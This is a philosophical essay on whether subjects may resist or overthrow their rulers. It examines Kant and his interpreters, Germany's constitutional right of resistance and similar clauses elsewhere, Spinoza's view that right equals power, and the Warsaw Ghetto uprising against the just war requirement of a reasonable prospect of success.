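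Christine Korsgaard, in *Taking the Law into Our Own Hands*, thinks Kant's argument leaves room for a good person to revolt without claiming a right to do so. When the institutions meant to secure people's rights are destroying those rights, someone who cares about justice may decide to break the law. This describes the conscience of many real revolutionaries well, but it gives them no argument that their neighbours are bound to accept, and Korsgaard does not claim that it does.

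### Whether a lawless regime is a state

A more ambitious reply is that some regimes are too lawless to count as states in Kant's sense, so his prohibition does not protect them. Arthur Ripstein develops this reply in *Force and Freedom* (2009). He relies on Kant's distinction between despotism, which has law and force but no freedom, and barbarism, which has only force. Subjects must obey a despot and work for reform. Ripstein classifies Nazi Germany as barbarism, under which there is no public will for rebels to displace and people are still in the state of nature. Kant says people in that state may force one another to enter a lawful condition, and those who fight a barbaric regime are trying to do so by founding a state.

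*Theory and Practice* gives this reading some support. Kant says that nobody can make a contract that leaves him with duties and no rights, because such a contract would take away his right to make contracts. Near the end, he considers the view that people are too unruly for rights and that rulers should control them by expediency alone. He replies that if there is no appeal to right but only to force, "the people may themselves ...". He meant this as a warning to those who defend such government, but the reasoning applies to any regime that follows their advice.

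Somebody has to decide whether a regime is barbarous or merely despotic, and this looks like the private judgement that Kant forbade. Katrin Flikschuh, who compares Kant with Locke in *Reason, Right, and Revolution* (2008), stresses that in Kant's theory individuals do not bring a right of enforcement into the state that they could later take back. Ripstein's reply does not require such a right. Nor does it add a new kind of judgement to Kant's theory, because subjects in a revolution already have to work out which of two rival bodies is the state they must obey, and they cannot leave that question to the state.

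The reply seems right, but it releases few people from the duty to obey. Kant says that subjects may not resist a head of state even if he has broken the original contract and governs tyrannically, so the Stuart kings' subjects would still have had to obey them. Even Nazi Germany had courts that settled ordinary disputes over leases and debts for most of its citizens. But the regime had put its Jewish subjects outside the law altogether, so towards them it was surely not a state. It is harder to say when lawlessness towards one group releases everyone else from that duty.

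### The clause of 1968

Some Germans who rebuilt their institutions after 1945 thought their country had been too obedient. The historian David Clay Large, in *Cornerstone of Democracy*, describes how Hesse in 1946 and Bremen in 1947 wrote into their state constitutions a right and a duty to resist unconstitutional authority. In 1948 a committee preparing the Basic Law, West Germany's constitution, proposed a similar clause. One member argued that such a clause might have led more people to resist the Nazis earlier.

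Carlo Schmid, a Social Democrat and law professor, led the opposition to the clause. He said that a person with the courage to stand up to the police would do so whatever the constitution said, and that demagogues would exploit the clause. He warned that it "would only lead many poor devils into temptation" and that nobody could save them from the consequences. The Basic Law of 1949 contained no right of resistance.

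The Federal Constitutional Court had to consider whether there was a right of resistance before it banned the Communist Party on 17 August 1956. The party had called for the overthrow of Chancellor Adenauer's government and claimed such a right as its justification. The court did not settle whether the Basic Law recognised the right, but said that if it existed, it could serve only to preserve or restore the legal order. The wrong would have to be obvious, and resistance would have to be the last means left because legal remedies offered so little hope. The Communists could not rely on such a right because they wanted to replace the legal order and could still go to court.

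The right entered the constitution through a political bargain. The government wanted emergency powers, which needed a two-thirds majority in parliament. According to *Widerstandsrecht* (1968), a political article from that April, the Social Democrats in parliament had made a resistance clause one of their conditions in January. The article defends the demand as a matter of checks and balances, arguing that anything that strengthens the executive should also strengthen the means of controlling it. Conservatives objected at first, but when student protesters began to invoke resistance, some conservatives decided that a carefully worded clause might be useful. Parliament added Article 20(4) on 24 June 1968.

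The clause gives "all Germans" the right to resist anyone who seeks to abolish the constitutional order, whether a general, a chancellor or a private gang. Article 20 describes that order as one in which power comes from the people and the law binds every branch of government. Germans may resist only if "no other remedy" is possible. A bad law, a corrupt minister or a single illegal act by the police does not meet these conditions.

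German constitutional lawyers have mostly disliked the Basic Law's right of resistance. Nowrot (2016), in *Jenseits eines abwehrrechtlichen Ausnahmecharakters*, collects their verdicts, including "failed" and "superfluous". Their central complaint is that the clause tries to regulate a civil war, which armies will decide. One commentator wrote that it is inapplicable whenever anyone applies it. Another complained of dizziness, because the Basic Law lets people take violations of their right to resist to the Constitutional Court, while a working court is a remedy that rules resistance out. In 2009 opponents of the European Union's Treaty of Lisbon tried to use the clause, and the court replied that nobody can invoke it in a case that asks judges to stop the alleged abolition of the constitutional order. Nowrot thinks his colleagues have given up on the clause too early and that it could have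 legal uses in normal times.

An emergency right's uselessness in normal times is only a minor fault. Its timing is a more serious problem, because a right that begins only when every remedy has failed may begin when resistance is hopeless. Large quotes the novelist Erich Kästner, who said that Germans would have had to stop Hitler before 1928, while the avalanche was still a snowball: "Resistance is a matter of timing, not of heroism." The court's wording reduces this problem a little. Under it, a remedy must offer a real prospect of help, so a packed court that never rules against the government might not count as one, even if it still sits.

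### Whether the clause answers Kant

Article 20(4) shows that a constitution can grant a right of resistance without creating a second head of state. It protects the existing constitution and gives nobody a right to replace it, so it does not license what Kant meant by revolution. If a general sends tanks to close parliament, he is the rebel, and Kant would have agreed that subjects need not help him. The clause goes further by permitting resistance to a chancellor or parliamentary majority that tries to abolish the constitutional order, but German law makes both subordinate to the constitution, so neither is sovereign in the way Kant's head of state is.

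This does not answer Kant's question about who decides. Once the courts are gone, each German has to judge whether the conditions hold, and others may judge differently. Large reports that after the industrialist Hanns Martin Schleyer was kidnapped in 1977, the police invoked the right to resist when they searched hundreds of homes without warrants. The terrorists they were looking for also claimed to be resisting. A court can decide afterwards who was right if the constitutional order survives or returns, but that decision will fall to the usurpers' judges if the usurpers win.

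The German right of resistance conflicts most sharply with Kant after a coup has succeeded. Kant told subjects to obey the new government, while the German court speaks of *restoring* the legal order as well as preserving it, so a German may go on resisting a government that has already taken power. Kant could accept this only if the new government was so lawless that it was not a state. The German rule seems better here, because people who plan a coup should not be able to count on everyone's obedience as soon as they have won. But the rule has no obvious time limit. After forty years of tolerable government, a right to restore the old constitution would begin to resemble the endless claims that Locke gave the descendants of conquered peoples.

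### Other constitutions

Many other countries' constitutions also grant a right to resist. *When to Overthrow your Government* (Ginsburg, Lansberg-Rodriguez and Versteeg, 2013) examined every national constitution written between 1781 and 2011. In the early decades, when few constitutions existed, as many as a quarter included such a right. The share then fell to about 5 per cent and stayed there for more than a century, before rising to about 10 per cent in the 1980s and 20 per cent by 2011. These figures use a broad definition that includes clauses like Germany's that defend the constitution against a coup, clauses that let individuals resist illegal acts by officials, and clauses that appeal to a natural right above the constitution. El Salvador's constitution allows "insurrection" only to remove the guilty officials, and it remains in force throughout.

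Ginsburg and colleagues test two explanations for why countries adopt the right, and find support for both. New democracies may adopt it as a promise about the future, so that citizens know when to act together if a later government turns on them. Leaders of coups may adopt it to excuse what they have already done. After controlling for wealth, past instability and other factors, they estimate that a democratic transition raises a country's annual chance of adopting the right by about 1.5 percentage points, and a recent coup by about 0.9. Few countries adopt such a clause in any given year, so these increases are more substantial than they look. The effect of coups comes entirely from Latin America, which accounts for about 40 per cent of all adoptions.

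These correlations are little evidence of what the drafters wanted. Ghana is one of the study's examples of a coup leader justifying himself. Jerry Rawlings seized power in 1979, and the constitution that followed contained a right to resist. He overthrew that constitution two years later. But on its face, the Ghanaian clause condemns coups. It protects the constitutional order against anyone seeking to abolish it, "should no other remedy be possible", which is almost exactly the German text.

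The study leaves open whether such clauses make any practical difference, and the cases it describes give mixed evidence. In Honduras in 2009, President Manuel Zelaya and the people who had removed him both relied on the same article, which allows insurrection in defence of the constitution. The case illustrates Kant's argument well. Fidel Castro, on trial in 1953 for attacking a barracks, cited the right of resistance in Cuba's constitution of 1940. The judges convicted him by two to one, though his speech made him famous. Large notes that the Soviet Union and East Germany required their citizens to resist abuses of power but severely punished those who tried.

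A constitutional right to resist can still help people coordinate. On the day of Ghana's election in 2000, soldiers began destroying ballot boxes at a polling station in Accra. In a radio interview, the president of the bar association, Joseph Ebo Quarshie, read out an article of the constitution that he said gave citizens the right to resist. The station kept replaying the interview, and within a couple of hours voters had chased the soldiers away.

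## Spinoza on right that reaches only as far as power

Baruch Spinoza agreed with Hobbes and Kant that subjects should obey rebels who have won, but for a simpler reason. He thought that a ruler's right is the same as his power, so whoever can make people obey has the right to do it. But rulers get nearly all their power from the people who obey them, so Spinoza concluded that a ruler who turns those people against him loses his right along with his power.

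Spinoza (1632–1677) spent his life in the Dutch Republic. Amsterdam's Jewish community expelled him when he was twenty-three. *Spinoza's Political Philosophy*, Justin Steinberg's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Spinoza's Latin teacher as a radical egalitarian, whom the French executed in 1674 for plotting to depose Louis XIV and set up a republic in Normandy. Spinoza was more careful and published *A Theological-Political Treatise* anonymously in 1670. He was still writing his *Political Treatise* when he died.

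### Why right equals power

In chapter 16 of the earlier book, Spinoza says that big fish eat small fish by "sovereign natural right". He means that nature has made them able to do it and no higher law forbids it. For Spinoza, God is nature itself, not a person who rules it from outside. God has a right to do everything, and since nothing outside God limits this right, it is the same as God's power. Nature's power is the sum of the powers of all the things in it, so each of them has a right to do whatever it can.

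The last step does not follow as it stands. A committee may have the right to spend a whole budget, but this does not entitle each member to spend whatever he can get. Spinoza gives a better argument in the *Political Treatise*. A thing needs as much power to go on existing as it needed to begin, and it cannot supply this power itself, so the power must be God's. When a fish swims, then, it uses God's own power, and God's right comes with it. Spinoza applies this reasoning to fish and kings, whereas Hobbes had said something similar about God alone. Grey quotes the passage from Hobbes in *The Metaphysics of Natural Right in Spinoza*. When Job complained that he was suffering although he had been just, God defended his right by pointing to his power and not to any sin of Job's.

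Edwin Curley, in *Kissinger, Spinoza, and Genghis Khan* (2021), suggests that Spinoza's best argument is about what a law is. A natural law that forbade certain acts would have to be a command from God. But a command makes sense only if someone can disobey it, and nobody can disobey an omnipotent being. This is a serious problem for anyone who bases natural law on God's commands, but not for Kant, who based people's rights on what free persons owe one another.

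The rule about fish also applies to human beings. A fool has as much natural right to follow his desires as a wise man has to follow reason, and nature forbids only "what no-one desires and no-one can do". Steinberg thinks "might makes right" is a misleading summary, because Spinoza is not recommending anything. To say that someone acts by right means only that no standard outside nature rules the act out. This is close to Hobbes's use of "right" for a liberty, but Hobbes thought people could limit their liberty by making a covenant.

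Spinoza thought that a promise binds only as long as keeping it is useful. Someone forced to promise his goods to a robber may pretend to agree and then break his word. Locke also released people from promises made to robbers, because the robber had used force, but Spinoza released them from free promises too. Someone who sincerely promises to eat nothing for twenty days, and then sees that this will do him great harm, may act as if he had never promised. A social contract can therefore hold a state together only if something makes it worth keeping.

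### How a state gets its right

Someone living alone in the state of nature has a right to do whatever he can, which is very little. He cannot defend himself against everyone else, so his right exists "more in opinion than in fact". Two people who join forces can do more than either could alone, so by Spinoza's definition they have more right. He likewise defines sovereignty as the right that comes from the power of a multitude led "as if by one mind", and whoever has charge of public affairs holds it. Each citizen has less right the more the other citizens together exceed him in power.

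In the *Theological-Political Treatise* Spinoza says that subjects must carry out even absurd orders, because resisting would make them public enemies and tend to ruin the state. He also holds that no act of the sovereign can wrong a subject, and that anyone who tries to seize sovereign power commits treason, even if the country would gain by it. But sovereigns have the right to command only "so long as they have the full power to enforce it". If they lose that power, the right passes to whoever has taken the power and can keep it.

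Hobbes also held that subjects no longer had a duty to obey a sovereign who could no longer protect them, and Spinoza's friend Jarig Jelles asked Spinoza how his view differed from Hobbes's. "I always preserve natural Right unimpaired," Spinoza replied in a letter that LeBuffe (2021), in *Spinoza and Hobbes*, dates to 1674. He added that a ruler has right over his subjects only to the extent that he has more power than they do. For Hobbes, subjects give up most of their right when they make the covenant, and the sovereign then keeps his full authority, however much they dislike him, until he can no longer protect them. Spinoza thought subjects never give up their right in that way and the ruler's right is a matter of degree, so a king whom half the country has stopped obeying has less right than he had before.

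Modern interpreters disagree about how much this separates the two. Sandra Leonie Field argues in *Potentia* (2020) that they have more in common than people usually think, because the later Hobbes also considered where a sovereign's power really comes from. Steinberg, in *On Sandra Leonie Field*, objects that Hobbes still gave the sovereign a right that does not depend on power, and that Spinoza's refusal to do so puts the burden on rulers to govern well. Field replies to her critics that the sword by which Hobbes's sovereign rules consists of what many people do under everyday pressures, so an official title to obedience does not guarantee that anyone will obey. But she accepts that the difference Steinberg describes is deep. The difference changes who is to blame for a rebellion. Hobbes blamed the rebels, whereas Spinoza mostly blamed the state, because "Men are not born civil; they become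 civil".

### What a ruler cannot command

Spinoza says that authority over people extends only to what threats and rewards can get them to do. Similarly, a right to do whatever I wish with a table does not include a right to make it eat grass. No threat can make a man believe that a whole is no greater than its part, or love what he hates. In chapter 20 of the *Theological-Political Treatise*, he says that nobody can transfer his "natural right of free reason and judgment", even willingly, and that a government which tries to control minds is tyrannical.

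Spinoza adds things that people generally abhor more than any other evil, such as testifying against themselves, killing their parents or making no attempt to avoid death. Hobbes derived a similar list from what people could have meant to give up, whereas Spinoza derives his from how people behave. His list therefore has exceptions, because some people do confess under threat and some go willingly to their deaths. He can reply that he is describing human nature in general, and that a state which depended on orders to do such things would not last long.

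A ruler who cannot order a belief can often still produce it, and on Spinoza's theory his right reaches that far. Spinoza admits that rulers can lead most of their subjects to believe, love and hate as they wish, and says that the firmest rule belongs to the ruler with the most influence over people's minds. In the *Political Treatise* he lists four ways to have someone in your power: tying him up, disarming him, frightening him, or doing him so much good that he prefers your wishes to his own. The first two give you power only over his body, while fear and gratitude extend it to his mind for as long as they last. You can also gain power over his mind by deceiving him.

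Spinoza also had practical reasons for leaving opinions alone. As Steinberg summarises them, people who have to say what they do not think lose the good faith on which a society depends, and people resent few things more than a ban on opinions they believe true. These are good reasons for a prudent ruler, but they do not protect subjects from a ruler who can manage without their good faith.

Spinoza holds that nobody can transfer so much of his power to another that he ceases to be a man. Subjects will always dislike insults and want to be free from fear, and rulers have always had to fear them. Spinoza quotes Alexander the Great, who asked his friends to keep him safe from plots at home and said he would face the dangers of war himself.

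### Indignation and the De Witt brothers

Spinoza says that when a king has accepted his power on conditions, no private person has the right to judge whether he should keep to them, since only the sovereign can interpret the law. But if the king breaks them in a way that turns most citizens' fear into *indignation*, the commonwealth dissolves and the contract ends. The "law of war", not the civil law, protects such a contract. The commonwealth also dissolves when a ruler murders and robs his subjects.

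Steinberg calls this a "naturalistic equivalent" of a right of revolution. It resembles Locke's appeal to heaven, except that Locke's subjects have their right before they have the strength to use it, while Spinoza's subjects gain right as more of them join in. A ruler who gives many people reason to combine against him has already lost some of his right, even before anyone takes up arms.

Spinoza's *Ethics* defines indignation as hatred towards someone who has done evil to another person, so bystanders can feel it as well as victims. Including bystanders matters because Hobbes had forbidden people to take up arms for a persecuted neighbour. Spinoza observes that people who see their neighbours suffer may become angry enough to act together, and that the ruler's right shrinks if they do, though he does not exactly permit them to act.

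But most subjects might not become angry when the state mistreats a few. Spinoza says that laws remain valid even if a few people, devoted to some religion, think them worse than any evil, and that the state may rightly restrain such people. A government that persecutes an unpopular minority therefore loses little right if most of their neighbours approve. Locke offered his "unfortunate man" little more, though he at least thought that such a man had suffered an injustice.

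People can also turn on a government that has treated them fairly well. In 1672 Louis XIV invaded the Dutch Republic and took several of its cities. Many people blamed Johan de Witt, who had led the republic for most of the previous two decades without a stadholder, the semi-royal office that the House of Orange had held. The Dutch gave the office to William III, who later overthrew James II in England, and De Witt had to resign. Soon afterwards a mob at The Hague killed him and his brother Cornelis. Spinoza admired De Witt. Steinberg repeats a story that Spinoza wanted to put up a sign at the site calling the killers the worst of barbarians, and that his landlord had to hold him back.

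Spinoza's theory did not allow him to say that the mob had violated a natural right. He could still think them barbarians, since he believed that people who act from hatred are weak and do great harm. But the killings show that people's indignation may have little to do with how badly their rulers have treated them. The mob punished De Witt for a lost campaign, but nobody had rioted over the victims of his republic, such as Spinoza's friend Adriaan Koerbagh, who died in 1669 after the authorities imprisoned him for blasphemy.

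De Beistegui's *The Politics of Indignation* contrasts recent protest movements, which treat indignation as good, with Spinoza's view of it as a kind of sadness and hatred that can destroy a state. Spinoza also knew that indignation could bring people together and so create a state. After the killings, he wrote in the *Political Treatise* that a multitude unites because of a shared hope or fear, or a shared desire to avenge some harm.

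Spinoza concluded that a state should not depend on its leaders' virtue or its people's good temper. In chapter 9 he blamed the fall of De Witt's republic on its defective constitution, which had left too few people in government. This is a little harsh on De Witt, but it fits Spinoza's view elsewhere that institutions should make rulers act for the common good whether they want to or not. He spent much of the book designing such institutions, including one-year terms for army commanders.

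For the same reason, Spinoza doubted that killing a tyrant would end tyranny. He thought Machiavelli may have meant to warn people against removing a tyrant while leaving in place whatever had made him one. A new prince who sees the crowd celebrating an assassination has more reason to be afraid, and so to become a tyrant himself. Spinoza's example in his earlier book was England, where people executed Charles I and got another monarch, Cromwell, under a different title.

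### Whether a successful tyrant does wrong

Jean-Jacques Rousseau attacked the right of the strongest in book 1, chapter 3 of *The Social Contract* (1762), without naming Spinoza. If force creates right, he argued, then anyone who overpowers the strongest man takes over his right, and people may disobey as soon as they can get away with it. He concluded that a right that disappears when force fails adds nothing to force. In his example, a man stopped by a robber in a wood has to give up his purse, but has no obligation to do so if he could keep it. Rousseau also answered those who say that all power comes from God, replying that all illness does too, and we may still call a doctor.

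Spinoza would have accepted nearly all of this. He said himself that I may trick a robber, and the doctor has as much natural right to cure people as the disease has to kill them. Rousseau shows that Spinoza's kind of right gives nobody a reason to obey when he could safely refuse, but Spinoza never thought it did.

The tyrant's victims are a harder problem for Spinoza. Genghis Khan conquered much of Asia, killed enormous numbers of people and died in power. Spinoza finds no essential difference in right between a state that a free people sets up and one that a conqueror wins by war, so he has to say that Genghis Khan ruled by right. Curley objects that this seems to leave no way to say that a successful tyrant does wrong.

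Steinberg answers with a distinction from chapter 5 of the *Political Treatise*. A farmer may cultivate his own field by right and still do it badly, and a ruler may likewise govern by right without governing in the best way. Spinoza readily condemns bad government. If only terror keeps subjects from taking up arms, he says, their country is without war but not at peace, and if they are led like sheep it is "a wasteland" rather than a commonwealth. Steinberg adds that, for Spinoza, a state ought to increase the power of its people as a whole, a standard by which Genghis Khan did very badly.

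This is a real standard, but it only partly answers the objection. With it, Spinoza can say that a tyrant rules badly, but not that he wrongs the people he kills. King David's murder of Uriah is a good test, since Hobbes had also denied that Uriah suffered any injury. Spinoza could say that lust had got the better of David and that kings who kill loyal soldiers weaken their armies, but neither complaint is about what David owed Uriah.

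Alexandre Matheron, one of Spinoza's most influential French interpreters, calls the equation of right with power "scandalous" in *Le pouvoir politique chez Spinoza* and says it is the only starting point of Spinoza's whole political theory. In *State and Morality According to Spinoza*, he argues that Spinoza did not think society exists for moral purposes, even though people need a well-ordered society to become good and happy. On this account, other philosophers imagine norms and then mistake them for part of nature.

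Matheron's reading seems the most faithful to the text. But Spinoza's case against any higher standard depends heavily on his view that God and nature are the same. Readers who don't share that view can accept his explanation of why rulers fall and still agree with Locke that a conqueror has no title to what he has taken.

### How much cooperation a tyrant needs

Defenders of Spinoza can also say that the successful tyrant is less powerful than he looks. Power in Spinoza's sense has to last, and lasting power depends on cooperation. Spinoza quotes Seneca's remark that nobody keeps up a violent rule for long. He also argues that no one man is strong enough to govern a state, so every king relies on commanders, counsellors and friends, and an absolute monarchy is a concealed aristocracy. Curley explains that threats cannot replace cooperation, because individuals are roughly equal in strength.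 A ruler can frighten the population only through other people, and at least some of them must use force on his orders without being forced to.

This part of Spinoza's argument is very strong, but it does not prove that tyrannies are short-lived. He himself notes that the Turkish state had lasted longer without notable change than any other, and that democracies were the least durable. He answers that slavery is not peace, which may be true but does not show that tyrannies end sooner.

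Field criticises interpreters who follow Seneca here. She distinguishes in Spinoza between the power to produce effects of any sort and the power to produce effects that come from a thing's own nature. A state under colonial rule may have a great deal of the first and little of the second, because outsiders hold it together. Right corresponds to the first kind, so a bad state can keep its right for a long time, either through outside pressure or because it has made its people depend on one another in well-designed hierarchies. This explains the Turkish case better than Seneca's maxim does. It also shows that a tyrant need satisfy only the people whose help he cannot do without, who may be a small part of the population, and can treat the rest much worse.

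In chapter 17 of the *Theological-Political Treatise*, Spinoza argues that if people could lose their natural rights so completely that they had no influence on affairs without their rulers' permission, rulers could "maintain with impunity the most violent tyranny". He thinks nobody would accept this, and concludes that everyone keeps some part of their right. He is confident of this because human beings have to sleep, fall ill and grow old, and cannot control a country alone.

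If a ruler could keep power without his subjects' cooperation, their indignation would not weaken him, and so it would not reduce his right. He still could not make them believe whatever he liked, but he would not need to. Under Spinoza's theory, he would then have a right to do to them anything he was able to do. This follows whether or not such a ruler could exist.

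## The Warsaw Ghetto uprising and the requirement of a reasonable prospect of success

In April 1943 a few hundred Jews, armed mostly with pistols and hand grenades, attacked the German forces who had come to empty the Warsaw ghetto. By Spinoza's measure they had hardly any right to do so, because they had so little power. Most people now think the fighters acted rightly. But many just war theorists accept a *success condition*, under which a war or revolt is justified only if it has a reasonable prospect of success, and the fighters expected to lose.

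The Germans sealed off the ghetto in November 1940, and in the summer of 1942 they deported about 265,000 people from it to the killing centre at Treblinka. When the deportations began, most people in the ghetto opposed armed resistance because they hoped the Germans would leave the remaining Jews alone. Young activists founded the Jewish Fighting Organization, or ŻOB, in July 1942. In January 1943 its members fired on troops who had come to deport more people. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Warsaw Ghetto Uprising*, the Germans massacred 1,000 people in reprisal but suspended the deportations.

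The Germans came back on 19 April. Lehnstaedt (2025), in *The Forgotten Resistance*, lists ŻOB's weapons as two rifles, a few captured machine guns, a few hundred grenades, some home-made explosives, and several hundred pistols with no more than fifteen shots each. He estimates that there were at most 600 fighters, including a separate right-wing group. On the first day the fighters drove the SS out of the ghetto. The Germans then cut off water, gas and electricity and burned the buildings one by one. About 50,000 unarmed people hid in cellars and bunkers, most of them until fire, smoke or flooding forced them out. ŻOB's commander, Mordechai Anielewicz, died in a bunker in early May. On 16 May the German commander blew up the Great Synagogue to mark the end of the uprising.

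At least 7,000 Jews died in the ghetto. The Germans sent another 7,000 to Treblinka and about 42,000 to Majdanek and forced labour camps, where the SS shot most of the remaining Jews that November. Several dozen fighters escaped through the sewers. The Germans counted 16 dead on their own side, while the Polish underground army put the figure at 86.

The fighters knew they could not save the ghetto. On 23 April Anielewicz wrote to Yitzhak Zuckerman, who was seeking help outside the walls, that only a few of the people in hiding would hold out. "Their fate is decided," he wrote (*The Last Letter From Ghetto Revolt Commander Mordecai Anielewicz*, 1943). But he also called the fighting the dream of his life, because Jews had defended themselves and taken revenge, and because people outside had heard about it. Zuckerman later told German investigators that ŻOB had prepared no hiding places outside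 the ghetto because nobody expected to live to use them. Marek Edelman, another ŻOB leader, said after the war that it was "just a matter of choice of how to die" (reprinted in Centrum Dialogu's *Edelman*).

Some evidence suggests that the fighters were more hopeful. A January 1943 leaflet, the *Call for Resistance by the Jewish Military Organization in the Warsaw Ghetto*, promised that "Whoever defends himself has a chance of being saved!" The leaflet was meant to rouse people, so it is weak evidence of what its writers believed. But Edelman suspected that Anielewicz had secretly kept "some kind of a childlike hope" of victory.

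### Where the condition comes from

Thomas Aquinas required a just war to have a ruler's authority, a just cause and a right intention. He did not mention success, as Neilsen (2023) observes in *Revising, or Rejecting, 'Reasonable Prospect of Success' in Just Wars*, but he came closer to it when writing about tyrants. In the *Summa Theologiae* he says that overthrowing a tyrant is not sedition, unless the disorder harms the subjects more than the tyrant did. In *On Kingship* he warns that a failed rebellion may provoke the tyrant to rule more harshly, and that rebels who win may become tyrants themselves. His condemnation of rebellion was therefore less absolute than the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests.

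Later theologians asked how good a ruler's chances must be before he goes to war. Cardinal Cajetan wanted him to be morally certain of victory. Suárez thought this too strict, partly because a weak ruler could then never make war on a strong one. He dropped the requirement for wars of self-defence, since the ruler has no choice about fighting them.

The modern Catholic Catechism is stricter about revolts. Paragraph 2243 allows armed resistance to a government only if the government has gravely and persistently violated basic rights, peaceful remedies have run out, resistance will not provoke worse disorders, there is "well-founded hope of success", and nobody can reasonably foresee a better solution. The Warsaw uprising could hardly have made things worse, but it was hopeless, so it fails this test. It makes little difference whether the Germans count as the ghetto's government or as foreign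 invaders, because paragraph 2309 sets a similar condition for wars of defence.

Just war theorists disagree about how binding the condition is. According to Neilsen, traditionalists treat it as prudent advice that a grave enough cause can override, while revisionists, who apply the same moral rules to wars as to individuals, treat it as a strict requirement. Helen Frowe, a revisionist, argues that a state, like an individual, may not defend itself in a way that is probably futile if doing so exposes bystanders to serious harm. Eckert, in *Private Military Companies and the Reasonable Chance of Success*, also denies that the condition is only prudent advice. She argues that a state or rebel movement that starts a hopeless war kills people on the other side without achieving anything that could make up for their deaths.

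On Frowe's argument, the requirement of a reasonable prospect of success protects bystanders, while on Eckert's it also protects the enemy. The case for protecting bystanders is much stronger. It is hard to believe that the SS men in Warsaw had a valid complaint against the Jews who shot at them because the Jews were bound to lose.

### Locke on hopeless cases

Three of Locke's remarks in the *Second Treatise* apply to hopeless resistance. In section 176, a robbed man with no means of redress can only be patient, but his son may take up the claim later. In section 192, a conquered people's descendants may free themselves once they have the power, and in section 208, a tyrant's few victims have a right to fight even if they are sure to die.

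None of these passages makes the right depend on the chance of success. The robbed man has to be patient because he can do nothing else, but he keeps his claim, since his son can take it up. Locke expected that people would rarely fight if fighting meant certain death. That is reasonable for most tyrannies, where a victim who submits will probably live. His prediction failed in Warsaw because the Germans meant to kill those who submitted too.

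Locke says that those who appeal to heaven by taking up arms must answer there for the mischief they have brought on their fellow subjects. This counts against a rebel who gets his neighbours killed, but not against one who throws away only his own life.

### Why a stronger tyrant is harder to resist justly

Suppose a revolt would lead to 1,000 deaths whether it won or lost, and would save 10,000 lives if it won. If its chance of winning is *p*, it would save 10,000 × *p* lives on average. This is more than 1,000 only if *p* is more than 0.1, so judged only by the number of lives, the revolt needs more than a 10 per cent chance of winning.

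Now suppose the tyrant buys better weapons, so that the revolt would cost 3,000 lives. It now needs more than a 30 per cent chance, although the new weapons have made its real chance smaller. Reprisals have a similar effect. If the revolt would cost 1,000 lives when it won but 4,000 when it lost, the calculation becomes

10,000*p* > 1,000*p* + 4,000(1 − *p*),

and the revolt needs a chance of about 31 per cent. A tyrant can apparently make it wrong to resist him by arming himself, or simply by promising a massacre.

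Lang (2024), in *Against the Odds*, illustrates the paradox with a bully. The bigger he is, the less acceptable it seems to stand up to him, so morality appears to favor the strong and encourage aggressors to grow stronger. Lang still thinks the requirement of a reasonable prospect of success makes sense, because soldiers fight under orders and civilians die whether or not they wanted a war. He seems right. When a hostage-taker has a bomb, police may hold back from storming a building for the hostages' sake, and nobody thinks they have taken his side.

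The calculation should also count only the deaths that the revolt adds. If the tyrant was going to kill 950 of the 1,000 people anyway, the revolt adds 50 deaths and needs only a 0.5 per cent chance of success. The Germans had decided to clear every ghetto, so the fighters in Warsaw could hardly add to the number of Jewish dead, and even a tiny chance of saving a few people was worth taking. By this calculation the uprising was justified. Only the Catechism's separate requirement of a well-founded hope counts against it, and that requirement looks mistaken in this case.

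Most tyrants do not intend to kill all their subjects, so most rebels have to weigh lives against other things. A revolt is *proportionate* if the good it does outweighs the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an argument by Richard Norman and David Rodin that political rights matter less than life and limb, so a war against a tyranny that violates only political rights is disproportionate. One reply is that such violations add up when a government commits them against millions of people.

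Another reply draws on Lang's example of a mugger who demands £50 and says he will kill anyone who refuses. Killing the mugger to keep £50 would be excessive, but the victim may at least push him away. If the mugger then tries to kill him, the victim is defending his life rather than his money. Lang concludes that the victim may use deadly force at once if he knows that resisting will lead the mugger to try to kill him. Subjects who march for the vote are in a similar position if the government is ready to shoot them. This is a good argument for using deadly force against the men doing the shooting, but the marchers' neighbours have threatened nobody, so their deaths still count in full against resistance.

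Revolutionaries also hope to found new institutions, whose value is hard to measure. Finlay argues in *Assisting Rebels Abroad* that this makes it harder to set a clear upper limit on the harm foreign states may do when they help rebels than when they intervene to stop a massacre. The rebels themselves seem to face the same difficulty. This should worry people who live near them, because a leader who can't say how much freedom is worth can always claim that it justifies more deaths.

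### Honour

Daniel Statman has given the best-known defence of the uprising against the success condition. Hereth (2022), in *Honorable Survivors*, quotes his account of the problem: if people may kill an attacker only when this has some chance of stopping the attack, the ghetto fighters had no right of self-defence to kill Germans. Frowe describes a smaller case in which a woman cannot stop a rapist but breaks his wrist, and surely she does nothing wrong.

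Statman answers that success depends on the goal. One of the ghetto's leaders said they were fighting for "three lines in history", and Statman takes their goal to have been honour. An aggressor treats his victims as mere objects, and by resisting they show him, themselves and anyone watching that they are not. Resistance of this kind cannot fail, since the act of resisting achieves the goal, so the uprising met the success condition.

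Hereth objects that if victims can keep their honour without fighting, killing was not necessary to protect it, and defensive killing has to be necessary. If they cannot, then Jews who went to Treblinka without fighting lost their honour, and so does a woman who does not struggle against a rapist. Hereth calls this conclusion morally atrocious. The objection succeeds, and events in the ghetto support it, because people there kept their honour without guns. When the Germans called almost 4,000 workers from one part of the ghetto to a labour camp, only 28 went voluntarily. Lehnstaedt credits the uprising's length mainly to the thousands of unarmed people who hid and refused to come out.

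Statman may well be right about what the fighters wanted, but they did not need honour to justify shooting at the SS. The Open University's *McMahan's criticism of Walzer* explains Jeff McMahan's view that their resistance gave the German troops no right to kill them. A man who is helping to commit mass murder has forfeited his claim to be spared by his victims, and he does not regain it merely because his comrades will complete the killing. It would still be wrong for victims to torture a captured guard for no purpose, but shooting at armed men who are rounding people up at least delays them.

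### Delay, witness and deterrence

In *Reconceiving the Reasonable Probability of Success Criterion*, McInerney says that theorists usually take success to mean achieving the war's just cause. If lesser results also count, many desperate revolts have better prospects than they seem to.

Delay is the easiest of these to defend as a success. The January fighting stopped deportations for about three months, which gave people time to build bunkers or find someone to hide them outside the ghetto. But the Germans killed 1,000 people in revenge.

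The fighters wanted to bear witness, and they did. The BBC reported the uprising in early May, and the French underground press spread the news. It is harder to say how many deaths this could justify. People may reasonably give up their own lives so that others will know what happened, but they have much less right to sacrifice a neighbour's life for that purpose.

The uprising was a poor deterrent. Neilsen suggests that a country that fights a stronger invader may discourage other invasions even if it loses, and this is plausible when the invader wants land or influence and will accept only limited losses. The Nazis wanted to kill the Jews and were willing to accept losses to do it. The mass shootings in the camps that November happened partly because Himmler feared more revolts after those in Warsaw, Treblinka and Sobibór.

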